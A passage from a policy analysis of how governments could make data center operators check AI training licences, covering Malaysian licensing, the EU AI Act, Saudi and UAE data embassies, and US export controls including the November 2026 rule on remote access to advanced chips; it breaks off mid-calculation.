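A cloud or telecom licence would be a better fit, because it regulates the service and the operator needs it to stay in business. Since January 2022, Malaysia has required cloud providers to register for a class licence under its Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. The government could make checking customers' AI licences a condition of the class licence and withdraw the registration of an operator that ignored it. It would need a separate rule for developers that train models in their own data centers,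 since they have no cloud customers to check.

Many governments also regulate data centers as critical infrastructure, meaning facilities whose failure would seriously harm the country. Hong Kong's law took effect in January 2026. The EU's NIS 2 directive on cybersecurity requires operators to register with a national agency and manage security risks, and senior managers can be personally liable. A&O Shearman adds that operators cannot pass their critical-infrastructure duties on to their tenants. These laws are meant to protect data centers from attack, but a licence check could use the same registers and inspectors to protect other people from what a customer does inside one.

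In January 2026, the European Commission proposed barring data center operators from using components from designated high-risk suppliers in their key assets, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover. This would take EU law slightly closer to regulating an operator's business partners, but unlike a licence check, it would restrict the operator's choice of suppliers rather than customers.

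Host states also sometimes agree to share their authority, as EU members did under NIS 2. The directive generally puts cloud and data center companies under the supervision of the member state where they have their main EU establishment, even if their servers are in another member state. If an EU licence check followed this model, the country hosting a data center could have to rely on a regulator in another member state, although its own police would still control access to the building.

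### Rules that follow the market

Governments can also regulate a model when it reaches their market, wherever the developer trained it. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU. The provider is normally the company that develops the model, or has another company develop it, and offers it under its own name. If the Singapore company sold access to its model in France, it would have to comply with the Act even though it had trained the model in Malaysia.

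The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. The provider must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw the model. The 90-day training run in the earlier calculation would take about 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold.

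The Malaysian data center would have none of these duties. A&O Shearman notes that an operator can come under the Act as a "deployer", or user of AI, if it uses an AI system to monitor its own cooling and energy use. Renting chips to a developer does not make the operator the provider of the developer's model.

A rule tied to the market would miss a developer that kept its model for its own use outside the EU. It also gives a government little power to interrupt training abroad, whereas a host state can stop a training run in progress. The EU could combine the two approaches by requiring licence checks at data centers on its own territory and refusing to admit models trained elsewhere without a licence. A developer that wanted European customers would then have a reason to choose a data center that could prove it had checked for a licence.

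### Where territorial power falls short

A host state can seize or switch off servers on its territory, but it may be unable to identify what a customer ran on them or close a single account. For example, an operator may manage a data center in Malaysia from another country, keep the encryption keys and customer records abroad, and employ only technicians locally to replace broken parts. The state could reduce this problem by requiring the operator to employ local administrators who can suspend customers. The parent company could still revoke their passwords, unless the law also required a local means of control that the company could not disable.

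Developers can also move a training job much faster than a government can revoke a permit. During training, they regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which they can resume. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a checkpoint that stores 16 bytes per parameter is 16 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it to another country in about 21 minutes. The developer would need chips and a copy of the training data there, but it could arrange both in advance.

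China's 2021 campaign against Bitcoin mining offers a partial comparison. Miners run large banks of specialized computers to process transactions and earn new coins. The Chinese government ordered them to stop and could shut down the sites it found, but it could not prevent many from shipping their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and others continued in secret. A large AI training cluster would be harder to hide than a mining site, because training needs more machines in one place and faster links between them. But a developer who rents chips could move to another country without shipping any hardware.

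A developer could use the same method to stay below a licence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and a developer performs 4 × 10^25 in each of three countries, one after the other. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but no country's records show a job large enough to need a licence. Running the parts in sequence would avoid the slow connections that make it difficult to train a single model at several distant sites at once. A licence law could close this gap by counting all the computing that went into a model, including any done abroad. The host state would then need records from the other countries or have to rely on the customer's declaration.

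Some governments would struggle even with computing jobs that stayed in one place, because officials would have to interpret computing records, recognize disguised training and judge whether an operator's estimates were believable. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that Malaysia does not currently require data centers to reveal who their end users are. Nvidia, by contrast, requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers. Malaysia's trade ministry makes verification visits to data centers as part of its regular monitoring, which would give it a basis for inspections, although inspectors would find it much easier to count servers than to find out who is using them from abroad.

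### The countries that host AI computing

How easily a developer could avoid a licence check depends on how many countries have suitable chips. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of six large cloud providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They used the providers' websites and customer interfaces to list each provider's cloud regions, which are groups of connected data centers that a customer can select, and then recorded which regions offered each of five types of Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip most used for AI.

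The six companies had 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. In 30 of those countries, customers could rent at least one of the GPU types. Only 17 had the A100, released in 2020, or anything newer, and only the United States and the Netherlands had the H100, the most powerful at the time.

| Location | Regions with GPUs | With V100 (2017) | With A100 (2020) | With H100 (2023) |
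|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 17 | 18 | 8 |
| 28 other countries | 52 | 45 | 21 | 1 |

*Some regions offered more than one type of chip.*

The researchers sorted countries into three groups. The "Compute North" had chips suited to training models, the "Compute South" had chips more useful for running finished models, and the "Compute Deserts" had no public cloud GPUs. If these categories still held, a licence check on the largest training runs would need the cooperation of only a few host states.

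The census counted regions, however, and a region might contain a few hundred chips or tens of thousands. Cloud companies treat chip counts as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed could or would supply them. The interviewees generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type, so counting chips would probably have shown even greater concentration. The census also left out Google's own AI chips, smaller cloud companies and private clusters, which some developers use to train their largest models.

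Several countries have gained substantial computing capacity since 2023. Malaysia then had one region with GPUs, the newest of which was the 2017 V100. By November 2026 it had about 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity, and industry sources told Teoh that roughly half of it served the Chinese market. The United Arab Emirates had no GPU regions in the census. Advanced American chips arrived there in May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*, and the first 500 megawatts of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi were due to open that year. A list of the host states needed for an effective licence check would therefore need updating as new sites opened.

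Competition for data center projects discourages governments from adding conditions. Data centers accounted for 95.8 billion ringgit, or 43.9 percent, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 percent in 2021. If one country required a licence check and its neighbors did not, it might lose the next project to one of them. The European Union is also trying to attract data centers, and its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would speed up permits with the aim of tripling capacity in five to seven years.

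A host state has more bargaining power once an operator has built a data center, because the operator cannot move the building or its grid connection. Strict oversight can also attract business if investors fear what would happen without it. Bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled while lenders waited for clarity on expected American controls.

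### Data embassies

Some governments have offered to give up part of their authority over a data center by hosting a data embassy, a facility in one country that operates under another country's law and control. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first data embassy agreement in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, and Monaco also keeps data in Luxembourg. The host and guest states need a specific agreement because, according to EnterpriseAM, the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, may not cover data centers.

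Saudi Arabia proposed a much broader version in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for consultation on April 14, 2025. The draft covers data centers and jurisdiction and, despite its name, contains no general rules for AI systems. A hub could be a whole data center or a physically separate part of one. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes two kinds of foreign state in the draft. A "guest country" signs an agreement with Saudi Arabia to set up a private or extended hub. A "designated foreign state" needs only Saudi approval for its law to apply to the data of its own companies and residents in a virtual hub.

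| Type of hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies | Who could require a licence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | The guest country's | The guest country |
| Extended | An approved company, for itself or its customers | The guest country's | The guest country |
| Virtual | A Saudi company, for its customers | The law of the customer's home state, for the customer's data and software | Unclear: the home state, Saudi Arabia or both |

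Saudi Arabia would have the least control over a private hub. According to O'Connell's *KSA* (2025), its officials could enter only in an emergency such as a fire, and the guest country's staff and equipment would have protections similar to those of an embassy. The only user would be a foreign government, which would in effect have to check its own compliance with the licence. Saudi Arabia could insist on outside inspection when it negotiated the agreement, but would find it hard to add later.

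An extended hub could give a headquarters state authority that it normally lacks abroad. If the United States were the guest country and had an AI licence law, it could apply the licence check directly to an approved cloud company inside the Saudi hub, without relying on an order to the parent. If the guest country had no licence law, neither government would require a check at the data center. Saudi Arabia could avoid this by accepting only guest countries with such a law, since they would have to guarantee that their operators complied with the rules. Saudi inspectors might be unable to confirm that compliance themselves. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) reports that the provisions for private hubs would also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agreed otherwise, while CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on immunities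 less clear for extended hubs.

A virtual hub would be more complicated because different laws could apply to the operator and to its customer's data. If the Singapore company rented chips there and Saudi Arabia had approved Singapore as a designated state, Singapore's courts could order the Saudi operator to preserve or disclose the customer's data. They would have exclusive jurisdiction over "customer content", which includes software as well as data and so would probably cover the model. But a licence check is a duty on the operator, which would still be a Saudi company. Saudi Arabia could argue that it was regulating its own company's choice of customers, and the customer could reply that the check interfered with content under Singapore's jurisdiction. The final law would need to settle this.

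Virtual hubs could also let developers choose a convenient law. A company could set up a subsidiary in an approved state that requires no AI licence and rent the chips through it. According to the draft quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, Saudi Arabia could still intervene if it reasonably believed that hosting the content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state". That could justify stopping a dangerous training run, but the lack of a licence alone might not be sufficient grounds to consider the run harmful.

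The Saudi Council of Ministers could end any of these arrangements to protect national security. Virtual hubs would then keep their legal status for a 120-day transition period, according to Al Tamimi & Company, while the agreement with each guest country would set the period for the other types of hub. The 90-day training run in the earlier example could finish in that time, so ending the arrangement would be too slow to stop it unless Saudi Arabia also used its power to intervene.

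The proposal does not appear to have become law. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported in January that Saudi Arabia had not enacted it, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* also describes it as a draft. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), published in July, does not include it in its list of new AI and data measures, though that list may be incomplete.

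G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is promoting a similar plan in the United Arab Emirates. G42 describes its "digital embassies" as agreements between governments that settle in advance whose law applies to the data and systems. The UAE Embassy says the company also gives American partners continuous information about the US-origin chips in the country. A host state could allow such foreign monitoring without giving up its authority over the building. To check compliance with an AI licence, the monitoring would also have to show who was using the chips and how much computing each customer had done.

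## Control through American chips: the foreign direct product rule

A US order to a parent company has no effect on a data center that no American company controls, but the United States may still have power over it through its chips. Most chips suitable for training a large model depend on American designs, software or factory equipment. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. They can apply to a chip that a Taiwanese factory made and a Malaysian company bought, even if it has never been in the United States.

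The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR. It controls foreign-made chips mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS has used the rule to control who receives chips, whereas a licence check would control who uses them afterwards. The rule is therefore a close precedent for US jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip, but a weaker one for requiring a data center operator to check licences.

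### How the rule applies to a chip made in Taiwan

The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, contains several versions of the rule in section 734.9, including ones for spacecraft, military goods, Russia and Iran. Paragraph (h) covers advanced computing chips. Its three tests concern how the chip was made, what kind of chip it is and where it is going.

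A chip meets the production test if it is the direct product of listed technology or software under US control, such as chip design software. It also meets the test if a "major component" of the factory that made it is itself a direct product of American technology. The regulation defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single essential American-designed machine would be enough, even if it only tested finished chips. An Nvidia chip made by TSMC, the main Taiwanese manufacturer, meets the test both ways, since Nvidia designs its chips with American software and TSMC makes them with American machines.

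The product test depends on the chip's classification. Advanced AI chips belong to category 3A090 of the US control list, and computers that contain them belong to 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090, as do some chips with a lower TPP but high performance for their area. The chips in the earlier training example perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so their TPP is about 16,000.

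A chip manufacturer may not know how powerful a customer's finished product will be, or who the real customer is. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, January 2025) addressed this. When a chip manufacturer or packaging company exports certain advanced logic chips, the EAR now presume that they are 3A090 chips for data centers. The company can overcome the presumption, but BIS narrowed the ways of doing so in November 2026.

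The destination test excludes almost nothing. It requires "knowledge" that the chip is going to "any location worldwide", or into a computer or other controlled equipment going anywhere. A separate clause covers chip-production technology from companies based in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

A chip that meets all three tests is subject to the EAR. Whether its owner needs a US licence to ship it depends on the type of chip, the destination, the user and the intended use. BIS can also notify an individual company that a foreign-made item falls under section 734.9 and needs a licence, so it could stop a particular shipment without first changing the regulations. Officials can give this notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days.

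### Re-exports, transfers and American parts

American control continues after the first sale. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and BIS treats a delivery from Taiwan to Malaysia as one. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's user or use within one foreign country, such as a Malaysian operator selling its chips to another company in Malaysia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes controls on both, as BIS notes in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

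Renting out computing power traditionally counted as neither. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). An operator that had obtained its chips lawfully could therefore rent them to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them. BIS partly closed this gap in November 2026 with section 744.24, which covers data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries.

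The EAR can also cover a foreign-made product because it contains American parts. A de minimis rule exempts the product if those parts make up only a small share of its value, counting only parts that would need a US licence for the destination. The limit is 25 percent for most countries and 10 percent for a few, such as Iran and Cuba. If a European company built a $400,000 server with $80,000 of such parts, the share would be 20 percent, so the server would be exempt if it were going to Malaysia but not if it were going to Iran.

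The exemption does not override the foreign direct product rule. If the server also contained AI chips from Taiwan that met the tests in paragraph (h), it would be subject to the EAR whatever its share of American parts. An operator could not avoid US control by buying its servers from a European or Malaysian manufacturer.

Some goods have no minimum share. One example is a type of advanced lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips, when it is going to a factory that makes advanced chips. But BIS does not apply this rule if the country that first exported the equipment has put it on its own control list, as Japan did in 2023 and the Netherlands in 2024. Like the Cuba licences before 1992, this exception is a possible model for exempting host states that run their own licence check.

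### The same data center under two operators

In the running example, a US cloud company's subsidiary runs a data center in Malaysia with chips from Taiwan. All the chips are subject to the EAR, and would be even if a Malaysian company with no American owner ran the facility. But the two operators would face different licence requirements. In November 2026 BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to, or transferred within, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement does not apply when the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States, as long as the supplier files reports.

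| Event | Subsidiary of a US company | Malaysian company with no US owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chips arrive from Taiwan | No US licence if the supplier reports the transaction | US licence |
| The operator sells chips to another Malaysian company with no US owner | US licence | US licence |
| The operator rents a large cluster to the Singapore company, whose ultimate parent is Chinese | US licence under section 744.24 | US licence under section 744.24 |
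| The operator rents the same cluster to a developer with no AI licence and no link to a D:5 country | No US export licence | No US export licence |
| The United States orders the operator's parent to refuse a customer | Possible | No US parent to order |

*The table assumes that no other US restriction applies to the companies involved.*

BIS could make the Malaysian company's licence to receive chips conditional on a promise to refuse customers without an AI licence, keep records of large jobs and perhaps accept inspections. It could not impose such a condition on the American-owned subsidiary, because the subsidiary needs no licence to receive its chips. The US government could give orders to the parent company instead.

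BIS could punish a breach by refusing the company more chips or by issuing a denial order, which bars a person or company from transactions involving items subject to the EAR. BIS could not shut down the data center. The regulations authorize BIS to carry out checks abroad, but officials must act consistently with the host state's laws "to the extent possible". The United States could also press the host government. In its notice of the November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS threatened import restrictions and tighter limits on chips for countries that tolerate evasion.

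Such a condition would work best for new chips. An operator that bought its chips before the condition existed never agreed to it, and might not need more for several years. BIS would have some influence over older equipment that depends on software keys, the codes that activate a product or renew permission to use it. The EAR control a key like the hardware it unlocks, and a new licence requirement for the hardware also applies to keys supplied later. Chips that run without a key would be unaffected.

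### From technical data to a worldwide rule

The United States has had some form of the foreign direct product rule since 1959. An older, narrower version remains in paragraph (b) of section 734.9. It covers goods that are controlled for national security reasons and made with US technology that required a written assurance, which is the foreign recipient's promise about where the technology and its products would go. The recipient had therefore agreed to the restriction in advance.

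BIS dropped that link to a prior promise when it adapted the rule for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. It had restricted American exports to Huawei in 2019, but foreign factories could still make chips for the company. In May 2020 BIS applied the rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American equipment. In August it widened the restriction to other companies' chips if Huawei was a party to the transaction. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although it had bought much of its American equipment before the new rule.

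Unlike earlier versions, the Huawei version also targeted a specific company (Learn Export Compliance, *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*). Three weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, a rule in the Federal Register (2022) gathered the existing versions into section 734.9. After the invasion, BIS wrote broader versions for Russia and Belarus. Also that year, it targeted specific Chinese organizations involved in advanced computing, as it had Huawei.

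The advanced computing version followed in October 2022. It initially covered chips destined for China. In October 2023, through its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS extended the wider set of chip controls to more countries and to companies based in places such as China, wherever those companies received the chips. The scope of paragraph (h) grew as follows:

| Date | Destinations and recipients covered by the advanced computing rule |
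|---|---|
| October 2022 | China |
| October 2023 | Countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except some US allies and partners; companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, anywhere |
| January 2025 | Any destination in the world |
| November 2026 | Any destination in the world, kept when BIS repealed most of the January 2025 rule |

The rule's worldwide scope would be useful for a licence check. Under the 2023 version, BIS would have had to add a country to the rule before it could control Taiwanese-made chips sent to an ordinary company there. Since 2025 the chips have been subject to the EAR everywhere, so BIS only has to decide which transactions require a licence.

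### The AI Diffusion Rule

The worldwide scope came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, with exceptions for the United States' closest allies and for some smaller orders.

Large operators could apply for a general authorization instead of a licence for each shipment, on terms that depended on where they were headquartered. A company based in the United States or one of 18 allies could get a single authorization to build data centers in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and those allied countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. A company with the equivalent of 1 million chips could have placed up to 70,000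 in Malaysia. US companies also had to keep at least half their computing power at home. Companies based elsewhere needed separate approval for each country, with a cap on the number of chips.

The authorizations came with conditions that operators would have to meet demanding US government cybersecurity standards, protect their buildings, vet staff and report on their chips. Like a licence check, these conditions would impose continuing duties on a foreign data center. But they mainly protected chips and models from theft or diversion, and did not require the operator to confirm that every developer had permission to train a model.

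The rule also covered model weights, the parameters needed to run a copy of a model. It created a control category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A new paragraph (l) in section 734.9 extended this control to weights produced abroad on chips subject to the EAR. In effect, BIS treated the data center as a factory, the chips as its essential equipment and the model as its product.

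The Singapore company's planned training run of 1.06 × 10^26 operations would have exceeded the threshold. The company would then have needed a US licence to send the weights from Malaysia to Singapore, even if no American had worked on the model. But the rule applied to moving the weights, not to training, so the company could have trained the model without asking BIS, kept the weights in Malaysia and let customers elsewhere use the model over the internet. It could also have avoided the control by publishing the weights.

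The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and operators never had to comply with it. But the text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS repealed most of it. The repeal removed category 4E091, so the product rule for model weights no longer controlled anything.

### The order to withdraw two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, an export control order led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). Anthropic disputed the government's reasoning, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller,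 2026).

The EAR already treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to that employee's country. But someone who types a question into Claude receives neither its weights nor its source code. BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it and did not receive controlled code or technology. The June order went further by cutting off ordinary use of a model. Anthropic's compliance shows that such an order can work quickly, but it is little evidence of whether a court would have upheld the order.

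The order also did not depend on the foreign direct product rule, because Anthropic is an American company and the government could order it to act directly. The same power would be harder to use against the Singapore company, which could ignore an American order if it had no staff, assets or suppliers in the United States. To claim control over that company's model through the chips, BIS would need a rule like the repealed one on model weights. Even then, it would need the data center's cooperation to stop anyone using the model.

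### The dispute over legality

None of the accepted grounds for jurisdiction clearly covers a foreign company's use of a foreign-made chip. The European Community objected to the 1982 pipeline sanctions partly for this reason. It told the US government that "goods and technology do not have any nationality" and that no known rule allowed a state to use goods abroad as a basis for authority over the people who controlled them. On this view, a Malaysian company does not become subject to American law by buying an Nvidia chip.

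Defenders of the rule often justify it on the protective ground, citing security. BIS argues that advanced chips could help an adversary develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. This is a reasonable argument for restricting sales to a hostile army, but a weaker one for a worldwide rule that also covers a Malaysian university or bank. The practical burden is reduced, however, because many transactions don't require a licence. A licence check for very large training runs would be easier to defend on this ground than a check on every customer.

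Another defense is that foreign companies agree to the restrictions. The United States could refuse to export its technology at all, so it can presumably sell it on condition that the buyer restricts what happens to the products. This reasoning fits the older version of the rule well, because that version relied on written assurances. It fits the Huawei version less well, because BIS imposed new restrictions on what foreign factories made with machines they already owned. Chips that have changed hands several times raise a similar difficulty, since the latest owner may have promised nothing. The European Community also objected in 1982 that a government that systematically encourages private companies to accept its authority by contract is evading the limits that international law places on that authority.

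Defenders can also point to decades of practice. The United States has controlled re-exports since the early Cold War, and foreign companies generally comply. But a practice becomes customary international law only if states also accept it as law, and a company may comply just because it needs its American suppliers. China's behavior helps the defenders more. In October 2025 it announced similar controls on foreign-made goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. It suspended them the following month as part of a trade truce, but having announced them, it will find it harder to argue that all such rules are unlawful.

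The strength of the American claim probably depends on how much of the chip is American. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, which is a stronger connection than a single American testing machine in a foreign factory. The claim is also weaker when the rule covers a chip's later use rather than its sale, because a good reason to decide who receives a chip does not by itself justify deciding which customers its owner may serve years later. If the operator accepted such a condition when it bought the chips, that would provide at least part of the justification.

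### Chinese chips

A chip made entirely without American technology would fall outside the foreign direct product rule. Fewer Chinese chips fall outside it than one might expect, because Chinese factories have used American machines and Chinese designers have used American software. In May 2025 BIS warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating the EAR, since their makers had probably used US technology without permission. The previous year, researchers took apart an Ascend chip and found a component from TSMC.

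The more immediate limit is enforcement. BIS cannot inspect Huawei's suppliers in China, and if Huawei sells the chips without seeking export approval, BIS has no approval to which it can attach a licence-check condition. It could threaten to cut off a Malaysian buyer's supply of American chips, but this would matter less to an operator that planned to use only Chinese ones.

Chinese chips were already good enough for large training runs by 2025. Huawei researchers reported that April that they had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips and 13.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common estimate multiplies parameters by tokens by six:

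6 × (1.35 × 10^11) × (1.32 × 10^13) ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 operations

This is just above the EU's threshold for a model that might pose a systemic risk, and about a tenth of the 10^26 operations in the running example. A later chip, the Ascend 910C, can perform about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly four-fifths as many as Nvidia's H100. At the 34 percent utilization assumed earlier, a developer would need about 48,500 of them to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

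Supply was a greater obstacle than speed. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, so one such cluster would have taken about a quarter of its output. Chinese customers wanted most of those chips. Huawei planned more powerful chips for 2026 and later, and higher production would leave more for export.

Malaysia has already considered this alternative. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a project to install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips there by 2026, but withdrew the announcement a day later, after it drew attention in Washington. If an American licence check made Nvidia chips much less convenient, operators in Malaysia would have more reason to consider Huawei again. A Malaysian law would avoid this problem because it could require the same check whichever chips the operator used.

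## The November 2026 US rule on renting computing power from foreign data centers

Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required foreign data centers to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power on chips subject to its export rules. If the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, someone in the supply chain needs a US licence. This is the closest any government has come to making data centers worldwide check their customers. But the check is based on where the customer and its parent are headquartered, so a developer from any other country passes regardless of what model it plans to train.

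### Why renting fell outside the earlier controls

The EAR apply when goods, software or technology move to a new country, user or use. A customer who rents chips sends code and data and receives results, but the chips do not move. Under BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing, Chinese developers could therefore still use chips they could not buy by renting them abroad.

BIS did control who could own the chips. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes a requirement, dating from November 2023, under which a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy a cluster in Malaysia, but not to rent the same cluster from a local owner. BIS first asked for checks on remote users in a narrower rule, which covered chip sales to China (Federal Register, January 15, 2026). That rule required, as a condition, that the recipient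 screen its remote users and keep out unauthorized ones.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, to close the gap by statute. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could regulate remote access to a controlled chip as it regulates exports. It then went to the Senate, and will lapse if the Senate has not passed it when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

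BIS used a different method in November. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to supply chips to a data center that will rent a large amount of computing power to certain customers, and it treats a later switch to such customers as a transfer of the chips. It does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows the 2009 position considerably but does not entirely overturn it.

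An operator could object that nothing is transferred when a new customer logs in to a machine that has not moved. BIS can reply that the EAR have long treated a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. That reply is plausible, but the House bill would have made it unnecessary. In the rule, BIS also makes assertions about the legality of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster describes those assertions as contestable. An operator might struggle to get a court to decide the point, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's export control decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

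The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for artificial intelligence.) Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Operators with questions about the text will have to ask BIS, even though it did not draft the rule.

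### What section 744.24 requires

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data center will use the chips to give certain companies access to a significant volume of computing power. These are companies based in a D:5 country or Macau, and companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, the sum of the processing performance of all the chips involved.

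Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), knowing a fact includes being aware of a high probability that it is true, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. A chip supplier therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask who the data center's customers are. BIS says that data centers, chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in D:5 countries or Macau. This inquiry is wider than the licence requirement. For example, a 20 percent Chinese stake would not normally make a Singapore company's ultimate parent Chinese, but the operator would be expected to find out about the stake and ask who controls the company.

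Suppose a Malaysian-owned operator orders 10,000 Nvidia H100s from a supplier in Taiwan and has already promised 2,000 of them to the Singapore company with a Chinese parent. Those 2,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a supplier that knows of the promise needs a licence under section 744.24 before it ships them. If the operator has no such customer when the chips arrive and signs the Singapore company a year later, the operator, rather than the supplier, must get a US licence before it starts the service.

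The duty also binds later owners. Morrison Foerster notes that the control on changes of use applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. A Malaysian company that bought its chips second-hand would therefore need a licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese-owned customer.

Several features make the threshold harder to avoid:

- The rule covers indirect access, so an operator cannot ignore a Chinese company that rents through a reseller in Singapore.
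- Computing power counts together across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and copy data as a single system. Splitting a customer's chips between two such buildings does not help.
- A supplier that knows of a prohibited use cannot rely on the exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts.

It is less clear how an operator should count several small Chinese customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes computing power for "companies". A cautious operator would add the customers' computing power together. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve D:5 customers from the rest, which would make the total easier to measure.

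The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is the only part of section 744.24 that depends on what a computing job is for, and it may be the hardest to check. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops large language models, and the same chips can do both kinds of work. An operator that cannot look at its customer's code would have to rely on the customer's word, perhaps supported by data on power use and network traffic.

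Operators that already served such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days from its effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS is thus threatening their future supply of chips, which matters most to operators that are still expanding. The threat does not stop operators from running the machines they already have.

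BIS will decide licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese customers outright. The agency's stated concerns include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Officials could weigh what a particular model might do, but nothing requires the developer to show that the model is safe.

### How much computing power the threshold covers

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The number of chips that reach the threshold falls as each chip gets faster:

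| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |

For either chip, a cluster at the threshold can perform the same number of 16-bit operations per second at its peak:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17

The number of days it would need for a training run is
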